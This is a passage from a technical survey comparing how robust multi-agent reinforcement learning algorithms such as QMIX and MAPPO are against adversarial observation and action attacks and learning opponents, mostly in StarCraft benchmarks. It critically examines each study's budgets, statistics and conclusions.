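EGA and Wolfpack use the victims' value functions to choose which actions to force, so they cannot attack MAPPO without a substitute for those functions. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, largely by the Wolfpack team, introduces an attack that avoids this problem. It alters observations and actions together, and its goal is to stop agents from influencing each other, not to minimise a value. The researchers tested it mainly on QMIX, but an appendix has results for MAPPO.

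### Measuring influence

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y,Z)$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $Z$ is what we already know. Suppose two Marines each fire at the left enemy half the time and at the right enemy the other half. If they always pick the same target, we can tell one Marine's target from the other's, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It falls to 0.19 bits if they agree three-quarters of the time, and to 0 if they choose independently.

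The attack splits the team at random into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, with $G_1$ no larger than $G_2$. The influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ has two parts:

$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t) = I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, \tau_t) + I(a_t^{G_1}; a_t^{G_2} \mid \tau_t)$$

$a_t$ is a group's current actions, $o_{t+1}$ is its next observations, and $\tau_t$ is the team's history. The first part is large when the actions of $G_2$ change what $G_1$ sees, for example when a teammate walks into view. The second part is large when the two groups coordinate their actions.

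As defined, the second part is zero for these teams. Each agent chooses its action from its own history alone, so once we know everyone's history, knowing one agent's action doesn't help us predict another's. In practice, the researchers train a neural network to predict the actions of $G_2$ from the history and the actions of $G_1$. The network predicts imperfectly, so knowing a teammate's action still helps, and the estimate can detect coordination. The strength of the attack therefore depends partly on how well the network has learned.

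### Hiding teammates and forcing a retreat

The observation attack sets some of the numbers in an agent's observation to zero. To choose them, the researchers train another network to predict the agent's next observation from the history, its own action and one teammate's action. They then swap the teammate's real action for one from a different moment. If the prediction of a number gets much worse, that number carries information about the teammate.

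In an example with one Marine in $G_1$ and seven in $G_2$, the attack set to zero the 35 numbers that described the lone Marine's teammates, five for each. SMAC also uses zeros for units that are dead or out of sight, so that is how the teammates look to the lone Marine. The theory only requires hiding $G_2$ from $G_1$, but the implementation also hides $G_1$ from $G_2$.

The action attack tries every action available to an attacked agent and forces the one with the lowest estimated influence on the other group. In the battles the researchers analysed, the forced action was a retreat. Marines left the front line, and a Medivac flew away from the wounded units it should have healed.

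The attack does not require a value function, so it can run on either family of algorithms. However, its budget is large. On 3m, 3s_vs_3z and 2s3z, $G_1$ contains at most one agent, and in the tests the attack forces that agent's action with probability 1. It therefore controls one agent for the whole game, whereas Wolfpack is limited to four or eight steps. On 8m, 1c3s5z and MMM, $G_1$ can contain up to four agents, and the probability at each step is 1/4.

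### Undefended QMIX loses almost every game

The researchers used the same six SMAC maps as the Wolfpack study. The table shows the win rates, in per cent, of QMIX teams without a defence. The last column shows a test with no attacker, in which one randomly chosen unit stands still for the whole battle.

| Map | No attack | Random | Fast gradient sign | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
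|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 96.0 | 45.0 | 76.3 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 71.9 | 66.7 | 6.2 | 5.2 |
| 2s3z | 97.6 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| 8m | 92.8 | 83.0 | 75.7 | 70.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| 1c3s5z | 98.8 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 83.8 | 52.7 | 18.8 | 80.8 |
| MMM | 98.6 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 65.6 | 29.5 | 0.0 | 51.0 |

The interaction-breaking attack did the most damage on every map, reducing the average win rate to about 6 per cent. But on the three smallest maps, disabling one unit was just as harmful. A unit that keeps retreating is also out of the fight, so those results do not show that broken coordination caused the defeats. There is stronger evidence of this on 1c3s5z and MMM, where QMIX could often win without one unit but rarely or never won under the attack. Even there, the attack may have driven off several units at once, and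 with two units disabled, QMIX won 35.4 per cent of games on 1c3s5z and 1.0 per cent on MMM.

The fast gradient sign results also differ sharply from those of MARLSafe, in which QMIX won 9.38 per cent of games on 2s3z. Here QMIX won 58.3 per cent, although the perturbation was twice as large. QMIX probably did better here because this version of the attack targets only one randomly chosen agent at each step.

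The attack also worked on SMACv2, which is harder than the original SMAC maps because the units and their starting positions change from game to game. In SMACv2's three five-against-five scenarios, undefended QMIX won 45.3 to 60.9 per cent of games without the attack and 5.4 to 11.3 per cent with it.

In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food, some of which is too heavy for one agent. QMIX's success rate fell from 80 to 48 per cent with five agents, and from 96 to 54 per cent with fifteen. The fast gradient sign attack lowered the original rates by only 11 and 4 points.

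### MAPPO on three of the six maps

The reported MAPPO results cover three maps and two attacks: the interaction-breaking attack and the random one, which adds noise to one agent's observation and sometimes forces a random action. The table shows these results beside those for QMIX, again in per cent.

| Map | QMIX, no attack | MAPPO, no attack | QMIX, random | MAPPO, random | QMIX, interaction-breaking | MAPPO, interaction-breaking |
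|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 99.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 | 75.4 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 2s3z | 97.6 | 97.9 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 3.1 | 11.3 |
| 8m | 92.8 | 98.5 | 83.0 | 76.6 | 7.3 | 4.7 |

These figures don't show which algorithm is more robust. The paper gives no attack budget or training length for MAPPO, so we don't know whether they match those for QMIX. Which algorithm does better also changes from map to map. Under the interaction-breaking attack, both lose nearly every game, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. The 1.5-point gap on 3s_vs_3z is about half a game in 32.

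The results also seem to come from fewer training runs than the five seeds the paper mentions. QMIX's result on 8m, 7.3 ± 3.6, fits three runs of 32 games with one, three and three wins, but five runs of that length cannot average 7.3. MAPPO's result on the same map, 4.7 ± 6.6, fits two runs, one with no wins and one with three.

The two algorithms differ more after training with IBAL (interaction-breaking adversarial learning), a defence in which the team practises against the attack. Under the interaction-breaking attack, MAPPO teams trained with IBAL won 97.4, 95.3 and 95.0 per cent of games on the three maps, compared with 91.7, 78.7 and 88.4 per cent for QMIX teams. MAPPO was also ahead on all three maps under the random attack. MAPPO may therefore benefit more from the defence, but the missing details about budgets and training limit this comparison too.

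The most useful missing result is how undefended MAPPO teams performed under the fast gradient sign attack. The researchers had evidently implemented the attack for MAPPO, since they trained a defended version against it. Reporting the undefended result would have tested MARLSafe's main finding in a second study.

### When bad values mislead the attacker

In the battles on 8m and MMM, attacks that minimise a value often made QMIX agents move back and forth instead of doing something consistently harmful. The researchers attribute this to the monotonic mixing network, which can give unreliable values for poor actions. They cite *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020), which analyses a game where two agents each choose A, B or C. The table shows the true rewards, with QMIX's closest fit in brackets.

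| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B or C |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 8 (−12) | −12 (−12) |
| **Agent 1 plays B or C** | −12 (−12) | 0 (0) |

QMIX underestimates the value of the best outcome and gets the rest right. Raising that estimate would make it overestimate the outcomes worth −12 or underestimate those worth 0, which would increase the total error. So the agents rate A lowest, play B or C, and earn 0.

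Suppose an attacker forces both agents to take the action they rate lowest. Both play A, and the team's reward rises from 0 to 8. The same method works against one agent, because a single A lowers the reward by 12. The errors matter most when several agents deviate from the plan at once, as they do under Wolfpack. They may be worse in practice than in this idealised analysis, because QMIX learns mostly from actions the team took, which rarely include the bad combinations.

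Such errors can weaken an attack and make a fragile algorithm look robust, while an algorithm with more accurate values could lose more games because the attacker has better information. On MMM, QMIX won 65.6 per cent of its games under EGA, which suggests a fairly robust team, but it won none under the interaction-breaking attack. Part of that gap comes from the interaction-breaking attack's larger budget, so it doesn't measure the effect of inaccurate values alone.

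It is unclear how much monotonic mixing weakens these attacks. If it weakened them a lot, EGA should outperform random actions by more against QPLEX, which does not have the monotonic restriction, than against QMIX. In the Wolfpack study, EGA lowered the average win rate by 5.1 points more than random actions did against QPLEX, and by 9.0 points more against QMIX. This rough check doesn't support a large effect from monotonic mixing.

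### Defences against unfamiliar attacks

IBAL draws new groups for each training game, so every agent has to cope with losing sight of different teammates. It raises the maximum probability of a forced action by a tenth whenever the team's success rate is at least 80 per cent. On 8m, IBAL teams learned to send a healthier Marine forward when a teammate was in trouble. On MMM, when the attack drove the Medivac away, wounded units walked to it, healed and returned to the battle.

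The next table gives average win rates over the six SMAC maps for QMIX with different defences, rounded to whole per cents.

| Training | Fast gradient sign | EGA | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74 | 68 | 40 | 6 |
| Against fast gradient sign | 97 | 71 | 61 | 9 |
| ROMANCE (against EGA) | 84 | 89 | 64 | 14 |
| WALL (against Wolfpack) | 89 | 92 | 92 | 14 |
| IBAL | 93 | 93 | 86 | 86 |

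Each of the older defences works well against its own attack, and WALL also transfers to EGA and false observations, but none of them helps much against the interaction-breaking attack. The researchers conclude that broken interaction is a separate weakness which the older defences do not address. The difference in attack budgets could also explain the result. On 3m, a WALL team trains against a few forced actions per game and is then tested against an attacker that controls one of its three Marines throughout. Training WALL against a longer attack would help to separate the two explanations.

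IBAL does not win everywhere. WALL is still better against Wolfpack, by about 6 points on average.

### Missing teammates and weaker units

Disabling a unit tests robustness without an attacker, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a value function. That would make it a fair way to compare the algorithm families, but the researchers ran this test only with QMIX. With one unit disabled, undefended QMIX teams won an average of 25 per cent of games across the six maps, WALL teams won 38 per cent and IBAL teams won 80 per cent.

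IBAL had an advantage in this test. Its agents train with teammates that vanish from view and retreat from the fight, which is close to playing without them. Experiments with one unit disabled also helped determine the group size and the number of erased values, so IBAL's settings were chosen partly using the same kind of test that later evaluated them.

They also reduced the starting health of the team's units by 10, 15 or 20 per cent. On 3m, undefended QMIX won 56.3, 62.0 and 1.7 per cent of games respectively, and on 8m it won 54.3, 52.5 and 0.0 per cent. The sharp drop at 20 per cent is probably due to the number of hits needed to kill a Marine. A Marine has 45 health points and loses 6 with each hit from another Marine, so it normally dies on the eighth hit. With 10 or 15 per cent less health it dies on the seventh, and with 20 per cent less on the sixth.

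*Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests QMIX, VDN and MADDPG with malfunctioning agents. Its defence, MARTA, trains a separate network to choose when an agent should fail and which one. Each failure carries a penalty, so the network learns to trigger failures when they do the most harm. The faulty agent acts at random or as harmfully as it can.

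In Traffic Junction, where cars must cross without colliding, adding MARTA raised QMIX's final return by 11.1 per cent and VDN's by 37.8 per cent. VDN may have gained more because it was more fragile to begin with or because it learned more from the defence. Mguni and colleagues used three seeds, reported the best saved version of each team and did not test MAPPO.

### SAJA: small changes to both

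*SAJA* (Guo, Liu and Zhou, 2025) also combines observation and action attacks, but keeps both changes small. It attacks MADDPG and FACMAC. FACMAC is a policy-gradient algorithm whose critic contains a QMIX-style mixing network, but its agents act through separate policy networks, so it is not a value-decomposition algorithm like QMIX.

SAJA is a white-box attack. It first takes 20 small steps to find a false observation, then 20 more to change the action that results. Each step tries to increase

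$$L = -0.01\,Q + 0.99\,\lVert a' - a \rVert$$

where $Q$ is the critic's value and $\lVert a' - a \rVert$ is the distance between the altered action and the original one. The limits are 0.02 for each number in an observation and 0.05 for each number in an action. The victims play predators chasing prey, either three predators after one prey or six after two. The table shows how far SAJA lowered the team's reward.

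| Task and algorithm | Reward without attack | 1 agent attacked | 2 agents attacked | 3 agents attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 predators, FACMAC | 194.66 | 5.15% | 7.73% | 9.90% |
| 3 predators, MADDPG | 134.59 | 2.64% | 4.52% | 5.44% |
| 6 predators, FACMAC | 311.55 | 1.32% | 2.97% | 4.81% |
| 6 predators, MADDPG | 33.67 | 2.43% | 1.63% | 0.50% |

With three predators, FACMAC always lost a larger share of its reward than MADDPG. With six, MADDPG lost a larger share when one agent was attacked and a smaller share when two or three were. But MADDPG had barely learned the six-predator task, and its drops there are no larger than the standard error I would expect from 2,500 games, about 2.6 percentage points.

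With three predators, which algorithm is more robust depends on the measure. FACMAC earned a reward of 175.38 with every agent under attack, more than MADDPG earned without an attack. FACMAC is therefore more robust by Li and colleagues' definition, which is reward under attack, but it lost a larger share of its reward than MADDPG did.

SAJA is also a weak test. Random changes of the same size to observations and actions lowered FACMAC's reward to 177.22, so SAJA's 40 optimisation steps lowered it by less than 2 more points. The critic may be part of the reason, because SAJA did less damage in 14 of 15 tests on defended teams when it relied almost entirely on the critic's value than when it used the weighting above. Nine of those tests used MADDPG, whose critic has no mixing network, so unreliable values are not limited to QMIX.

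Some defended MADDPG teams lost a larger share of their reward than undefended ones. When all three predators were attacked, the team with PAAD, a defence against false observations, lost 6.89 per cent of its reward, compared with 5.44 per cent for the undefended team. Guo, Liu and Zhou suggest that better training gives the attacker more precise gradients to follow. But the PAAD team started from a higher reward and still earned slightly more under attack, 130.69 to the undefended team's 127.26.

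## Attacks that need no access to the victim's network

Most of the attacks so far use numbers from the victim's networks, such as action values, which mean different things in a value network and a policy network.

A black-box attack relies only on the agents' observations, actions or rewards, which have the same form whichever algorithm trained the team. An attacker can therefore run the same procedure against QMIX and MAPPO without being misled by inaccurate action values in the victim's network.

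Many black-box attackers have to learn about their victim, and they may learn more about one victim than another. Suppose an attacker trains a copy of each agent by watching it play. A few recordings are enough to copy a QMIX agent that always fires in a given situation, but many more are needed to match the proportions of a MAPPO agent that fires 70 per cent of the time and retreats otherwise. With equal data, the attacker might copy QMIX better, which would make QMIX look more fragile than it is. The bias could also run the other way, because the copy must locate the exact point at which a QMIX agent switches actions.

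MARLSafe's traitor, which was trained separately against each team, has the same problem. One remedy is to train several attackers per victim, keep the most damaging one and check that further training does not make it more damaging.

### Making teammates disagree

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies an attacker that can add small errors to the agents' observations but never sees their actions, rewards or networks.

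These attacks exploit teammates' need for a consistent picture of the world. In StarCraft, several agents often shoot at the weakest enemy together. If small errors make the left enemy look weakest to one agent and the right enemy look weakest to another, they split their fire.

The main attack, Align, first records the agents' observations for 5,000 time steps. It then trains a network $f$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of its teammates, $o_{-i}$. The prediction error for a team of $n$ agents is

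$$J(o) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big(f(o_{-i}) - o_i\big)^2$$

A large error means that the agents' views are no longer consistent with each other. During the attack, Align takes ten small steps to find the perturbation that raises this error most, without changing any number by more than $\epsilon$. For example, if two agents both see an object at position 0.50 and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the attacker can move one reading to 0.55 and the other to 0.45, so that they differ by 0.10 although each is off by only 0.05.

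A second attack, Hadamard, requires no information about the team beyond the number of agents and the length of their observations. It adds or subtracts $\epsilon$ in a fixed pattern. With three agents and four numbers each, the pattern is:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ |
| Agent 2 | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |
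| Agent 3 | $+\epsilon$ | $+\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ | $-\epsilon$ |

Any two agents receive the same error in half of the altered numbers and opposite errors in the other half. The method builds these patterns only in lengths that are powers of two and leaves the remaining numbers unchanged. On the StarCraft map 10m_vs_11m, it changes 64 of the 105 numbers in an observation. That map is one of three StarCraft tasks where Hadamard did little better than random noise. The unchanged numbers can't be the whole reason, because 27m_vs_30m is another of the three, and there the attack leaves only 29 of 285 numbers unchanged.

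When Hadamard beats noise, disagreement may not be the only cause. Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has an average size of $\epsilon/2$, while every change Hadamard makes has size $\epsilon$. Andam and colleagues also tried other kinds of noise, including normal noise with a standard deviation of $\epsilon$, but randomly adding or subtracting exactly $\epsilon$ would have been a closer comparison.

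### QMIX and MAPPO under the Align attack

Ten of the 22 tasks are in Level-Based Foraging, six are in StarCraft and six are in a simulated warehouse where robots fetch shelves. Andam and colleagues attacked MAPPO on all 22, but attacked QMIX only on the foraging and StarCraft tasks because QMIX performs poorly in the warehouse even without an attack.

The comparison uses the percentage of return that each algorithm loses, averaged over a benchmark's tasks and plotted as curves. The two algorithms' losses were nearly identical in Level-Based Foraging, but in StarCraft, Align tended to hurt QMIX more when the perturbations were large.

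The StarCraft result agrees with MARLSafe's, where QMIX lost far more games than MAPPO under false observations. MARLSafe's formula may treat the two algorithms' scores unequally, but Align does not use those scores, so this flaw cannot explain both results. A lack of data for attacking MAPPO is also unlikely to be the explanation, because recording 1,000 steps from MAPPO teams was enough for an effective attack, and recording 100,000 made no noticeable difference.

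The evidence is still modest. The confidence intervals come from 50 test games per task, so they don't measure how much separately trained teams would differ. MAPPO's training settings varied between StarCraft tasks, while QMIX used the same settings for all of them. The percentages also omit how well each team played before the attack.

The foraging result counts against the simplest explanation for QMIX's weakness, which is that its agents always take the highest-scoring action. If that were the only reason, QMIX should have lost more than MAPPO in foraging too. However, the foraging budgets went up to 0.75, compared with 0.2 in StarCraft, and an attack that ruins both teams' performance leaves little room for a difference between them.

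Andam and colleagues compare QMIX and MAPPO only under Align. Hadamard would have allowed an even cleaner comparison, because its perturbations do not depend on the victim at all.

Their other results are for MAPPO only. Return sometimes understates the harm, because a team may finish its task but take much longer. On one foraging task with three agents, the largest perturbations made games 286 per cent longer. The choice of victims also matters when the attacker can reach only some of the agents. The attacker can use Align's network to find the agents whose observations are easiest to predict from those of the other agents. Using Hadamard on those agents rather than on random ones increased the loss of return by an average of 11.5 percentage points in foraging and about 6 in each of the other benchmarks.

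### A traitor that steers its teammates

*Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker full control of one agent. Like MARLSafe's traitor, the attacker earns reward when the team does badly, but it also earns reward for changing what its teammates do. It has access to the full state during training, but afterwards acts only on what its own agent observes. It never uses its teammates' networks.

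An obvious way to measure the traitor's influence is the mutual information between its action $a^\alpha$ and a teammate's next action $a_i'$:

$$I(a^\alpha; a_i' \mid s, a^\nu) = H(a_i' \mid s, a^\nu) - H(a_i' \mid s, a^\alpha, a^\nu)$$

Here $s$ is the state and $a^\nu$ stands for the teammates' current actions. The traitor can increase this quantity without influencing anyone. For example, if it walks wherever the team was already going, its action becomes a better predictor of the teammate's, which lowers the second entropy. In the experiments, traitors rewarded for mutual information often did less damage than traitors with no reward for influence.

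Adversarial minority influence (AMI) therefore drops the second entropy. It also tries to steer teammates toward specific actions instead of making them unpredictable. A second learning agent picks a harmful action for each teammate, and the traitor earns a bonus when a network predicts that the teammate will take it. AMI thus uses the influence between teammates, unlike the interaction-breaking attack, which cuts them off from each other.

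Li, Guo and colleagues trained every victim with MAPPO, so their results can't be used to rank algorithms by robustness. They used six StarCraft tasks, six Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks and a task in which ten small, real wheeled robots had to gather in one place, with five seeds for each experiment. AMI did more damage than the four other attacks on 10 of the 12 simulated tasks. In the StarCraft task 10m_vs_11m, the traitor drew some teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups and spread its fire over several targets. In the robot task, the traitor drove off under the other attacks and the rest still gathered, but under AMI one robot joined the traitor instead.

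The doubt about MARLSafe's traitor applies here too. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the victims may fail simply because they have lost an ally. In its tests, making one agent act at random was alone enough to raise the failure rate sharply.

Losing an ally could explain the total damage, but not AMI's lead over the rival attacks, because those attacks controlled the same agent and so took an ally from the team too. The robot that followed the traitor also shows that an attacker can mislead a teammate.

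Repeating the experiment on QMIX would require careful tuning. The traitor's reward is $r^\alpha + \lambda I$, where $r^\alpha$ rewards the team's failure, $I$ is now AMI's influence bonus and $\lambda$ sets the bonus's weight. The best weight was 0.1 on one StarCraft map and 1 on a simulated running robot. If researchers tuned $\lambda$ against MAPPO and then reused it against QMIX, QMIX might look more robust because the attacker was badly tuned.

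### Attacking a copy of QMIX

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, ran AMI against QMIX as a baseline for their own attack, AdapAM. AdapAM alters one agent's observation at a time. At each step, a policy trained to lower the team's reward picks an agent and a harmful action for it. The attacker then needs a false observation that will make the agent take that action.

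To find one without access to the agent's network, AdapAM trains a copy of each agent from recorded observations and actions. A second network learns to tell the copy's actions from the real agent's, while the copy trains to make them indistinguishable. The attacker then looks for the false observation $\tilde o$ that minimises

$$\lVert o - \tilde o \rVert + \max\Big(\max_{a \ne \tilde a} Z(a) - Z(\tilde a),\ 0\Big)$$

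where $o$ is the true observation, $\tilde a$ is the harmful action and $Z(a)$ is the copy's raw score for action $a$ when it receives $\tilde o$. Suppose the harmful action is to retreat, which scores 1, and firing scores 3. The second term is then 2, and it falls to 0 once retreating scores at least as high as every other action. Only differences between scores count, which avoids the weakness of MARLSafe's formula. The copy is always a policy network, so the same search could be used against either family.

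The policy that picks the targets receives the full state and learns from the team's reward, so the attacker needs an environment in which to train it against the real team. Chen, Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe this as a strict black-box setting in which the attacker has access only to observations and actions.

The experiments cover only ordinary QMIX teams and teams hardened with ROMANCE, so they include no policy-gradient algorithm for comparison. The table shows win rates, in per cent, when the attacker acts at every step. The last two tasks come from Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

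| Task | QMIX, no attack | QMIX, AdapAM | QMIX, AMI | ROMANCE, no attack | ROMANCE, AdapAM | ROMANCE, AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 100 | 0 | 17 | 91 | 0 | 19 |
| 8m | 100 | 0 | 25 | 94 | 0 | 22 |
| bane_vs_bane | 100 | 22 | 36 | 90 | 24 | 33 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 94 | 28 | 39 | 84 | 29 | 37 |
| Football, counterattack | 100 | 0 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 6 |
| Football, 3 against 1 | 100 | 0 | 16 | 98 | 0 | 16 |

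AdapAM also lowered QMIX's reward on two tasks with moving particles, from −547 to −1,059 and from −9.7 to −38.8. ROMANCE gave almost no protection. Under AMI, the six win rates average 23.0 per cent for ordinary QMIX and 22.2 per cent for teams trained with ROMANCE. ROMANCE trains teams against a few forced actions per game, so an attack at every step forces far more actions than they faced in training.

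These results cannot be combined with the original AMI experiments to compare QMIX with MAPPO, because Li, Guo and colleagues measured the attacker's reward, while the later study measured the team's reward and win rate.

The AMI attackers may also have been weak on some maps. On 8m, QMIX still won 25 per cent of games with a traitor in the team, but it won only 13.3 per cent in the interaction-breaking study when one unit stood still. The teams were different, but a well-trained traitor should do at least as much harm as an idle unit. On 1c3s5z the traitor did much more harm, as QMIX won 17 per cent of games with a traitor and 80.8 per cent with an idle unit.

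AdapAM could still be useful for comparing the families, because it searches for the smallest change that produces a given action. Against QMIX, the largest change to any one number was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the task. Researchers could use the same method to measure how large a change is needed to alter a MAPPO agent's most likely action. This would show how close each agent is to switching actions, which a win rate under a fixed budget measures only indirectly.

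### MADDPG and QMIX with a compromised agent

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon et al., 2022) attacked one algorithm from each family by taking over a single agent. It tested MADDPG on two games with moving particles and QMIX on the StarCraft map 3m, so it never ran both algorithms on the same task.

In the first particle game, cooperative navigation, three agents must each cover a different landmark. In the second, physical deception, two agents try to reach a target while hiding its position from an opponent by also covering a decoy.

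Liu and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the compromised agent's actions:

- The random attack replaces actions at randomly chosen steps.
- The timed attack strikes when the agent strongly prefers one action over another.
- The counterfactual attack looks for actions that will change the teammates' behaviour most over the next few steps.
- The zero-sum attack learns to minimise the team's reward.

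Each attack was run with white-box and black-box access. A black-box attacker has to work out the reward from recorded games and train copies of the teammates. The table shows the black-box results for the timed attack. In the physical deception task, a larger distance is worse for the team.

| Task | Algorithm | Measure | No attack | A quarter of steps | Every step | Loss of reward, every step |
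|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation | MADDPG | Landmarks covered | 1.611 | 1.333 | 0.688 | 33.0% |
| Physical deception | MADDPG | Distance to target | 0.163 | 0.343 | 0.680 | 85.0% |
| StarCraft 3m | QMIX | Win rate | 95.5% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 89.6% |

The paper reports reward losses of 33 to 89.6 per cent across the three environments. Readers can infer little about the algorithms from this range, because the same algorithm's losses varied widely between tasks. With white-box access, the timed attack reduced MADDPG's reward by 86.6 per cent in physical deception but by 33.1 per cent in the other game. It reduced QMIX's reward by 84 per cent on StarCraft, which is close to MADDPG's loss in physical deception.

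The lowest figure, 33.0 per cent, is the reduction in reward that the black-box attack caused in cooperative navigation. The same attack reduced the number of covered landmarks by 57 per cent, so the size of the effect depends on the measure.

Liu and colleagues say the timed attack does the most damage because it strikes only at important moments. That can't explain the reward losses above, since the attacker was acting at every step, so the timed and random attacks could differ only in the actions they forced.

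The strength of a black-box attack can also depend heavily on the attacker's learning. When the zero-sum attack changed a quarter of the compromised agent's actions, QMIX won 21.0 per cent of games with white-box access and 52.8 per cent with black-box access. The black-box version did less harm than random actions at the same rate, which left QMIX with 47.5 per cent. Testing QMIX against only this black-box attack would make it seem far more robust than it is.

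Errors in the copies affected attacks on the two algorithms differently. Against MADDPG, the counterfactual attack was weaker with black-box access in both games and at every attack rate. Against QMIX, it was stronger at the lowest rate, where the team won 13.5 per cent of games instead of 19.0, and slightly weaker at the next lowest. Liu and colleagues suggest that the copies fail in situations the attacker did not record because they do not arise when the team plays normally. The attack predicts several steps ahead, so these errors build up.

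Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The random attack should not benefit from access to the victim's network, but at the quarter rate QMIX won 32.0 per cent of games in the white-box test and 47.5 per cent in the black-box test. If the two tests were otherwise the same, repeating the same attack on QMIX changed its win rate by 15.5 points.

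## Tests with learning opponents and changed environments

The attacks described so far tamper with the team. A team can also fail when every agent observes correctly and carries out its chosen actions, because the opponent or environment has changed since training. Researchers use "robust" for three different abilities: keeping up with an opponent that learns, coping with changed dynamics, and withstanding an attack on a teammate.

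Tests with learning opponents and tests with changed environments are related, because a team experiences its opponent as part of the environment. In the formal model, the transition function includes the opponent's behaviour. An opponent with a new but fixed policy changes that function once, while a learning opponent keeps changing it.

### StarCraft+: two algorithms train against each other

In SMAC, a team can win by exploiting the weaknesses of one scripted enemy. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the script with a second team of learning agents. In its paired mode, two algorithms control one side each, and both keep learning for 10 million time steps. The main comparison used seven maps with identical units and mirrored starting positions. Both sides lose points for a draw, since they might otherwise learn to avoid each other.

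They tested eight algorithms:

| Group | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Value-based | VDN, QMIX, QPLEX, QTRAN, independent Q-learning |
| Policy-based | DOP, FOP, COMA |

QTRAN is a value-decomposition method with a looser link between the agents' values and the team value. Independent Q-learning is not a value-decomposition method because it has no team value. The tests do not include MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO.

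Each algorithm played against all eight algorithms, including a copy of itself, and its score is the average of the eight win rates. DOP led on four of the seven maps for most of training, and QMIX led on two. An algorithm counts as leading if its win rate is at least 1/32 above the others, which is one game in a test of 32, so a lead may be small. The win rates appear only as curves. DOP and QMIX finished almost level on 8m and 2s3z, while DOP had a substantial lead on MMM and 25m (25 Marines a side). Averaged over all maps, VDN, QMIX and QPLEX started behind DOP and finished close to it.

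Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that policy-based methods are more effective on hard maps. DOP's results support this, as do FOP's on two of the four hard maps, although FOP did poorly on 25m. But the policy-based group includes both the best algorithm and the weakest overall, COMA, so whether an algorithm is policy-based is a poor guide to its performance.

They also describe the value-based algorithms as more stable, because their win rates rose steadily while those of the policy-based algorithms tended to fall after a good start. The scoring could produce much of this pattern. One side's win is the other side's loss, so the average win rate across all the algorithms cannot rise much above 50 per cent. If QMIX improves, some of its opponents must win less often, even if they play as well as before.

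Paired scores also don't measure robustness as defined earlier, because the teams are still learning. An algorithm can score well by adapting quickly even if its teams are fragile once training ends.

### Why DOP lost to COMA with one extra Marine

On 5m_vs_6m, Li, Zhang and colleagues gave COMA six Marines and had every algorithm play against it with five. Almost all failed, including DOP, and only QMIX occasionally made slight progress, late in training. The researchers conclude that the algorithms are extremely sensitive to small differences in troops.

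However, one extra Marine is a considerable advantage. Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, says that when every unit can fire at every enemy, a side's strength grows roughly with the square of its size, because a larger side deals more damage and takes longer to wear down. In this model, six Marines are $36/25 = 1.44$ times as strong as five, and with equal skill they should win with about $\sqrt{36-25} \approx 3.3$ Marines left. Li, Zhang and colleagues themselves say that nine Marines cannot beat ten.

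DOP's advantage in skill was therefore too small to make up for the missing Marine. Any algorithm of similar skill would probably have lost too, so the defeat isn't evidence that DOP is fragile.

### DOP belongs partly to both families

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients) trains one critic for the whole team. To judge an agent's action, it compares the team value with the average over the actions that agent could have taken, while its teammates' actions stay the same:

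$$A_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid \tau_i)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

Suppose the team's value is 10 if an agent fires and 4 if it retreats, and the agent picks each action half the time. The average is 7, so firing has an advantage of 3 and becomes more likely. This advantage depends on what the teammates did at that moment, so their mistakes and exploratory actions make the agent's updates noisy.

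Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, reduce this noise by splitting the critic into one part per agent:

$$Q_{tot} = \sum_i k_i(\tau)\, Q_i(\tau, a_i) + b(\tau), \qquad k_i \ge 0$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole team's history, and networks use it to compute the weights $k_i$ and the offset $b$. Without the weights and offset, this would be VDN's sum. Each agent still has a policy network, which learns only from that agent's part of the critic.

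Splitting the critic also makes it practical to learn from old data, which requires the average team value under the agents' current policies. For eight agents with ten actions each, an undivided critic would have to evaluate 100 million joint actions to compute this average, whereas DOP (decomposed off-policy policy gradients) needs only 80 individual values. DOP learns from both old and fresh data, and Li, Zhang and colleagues credit this combination for its success.

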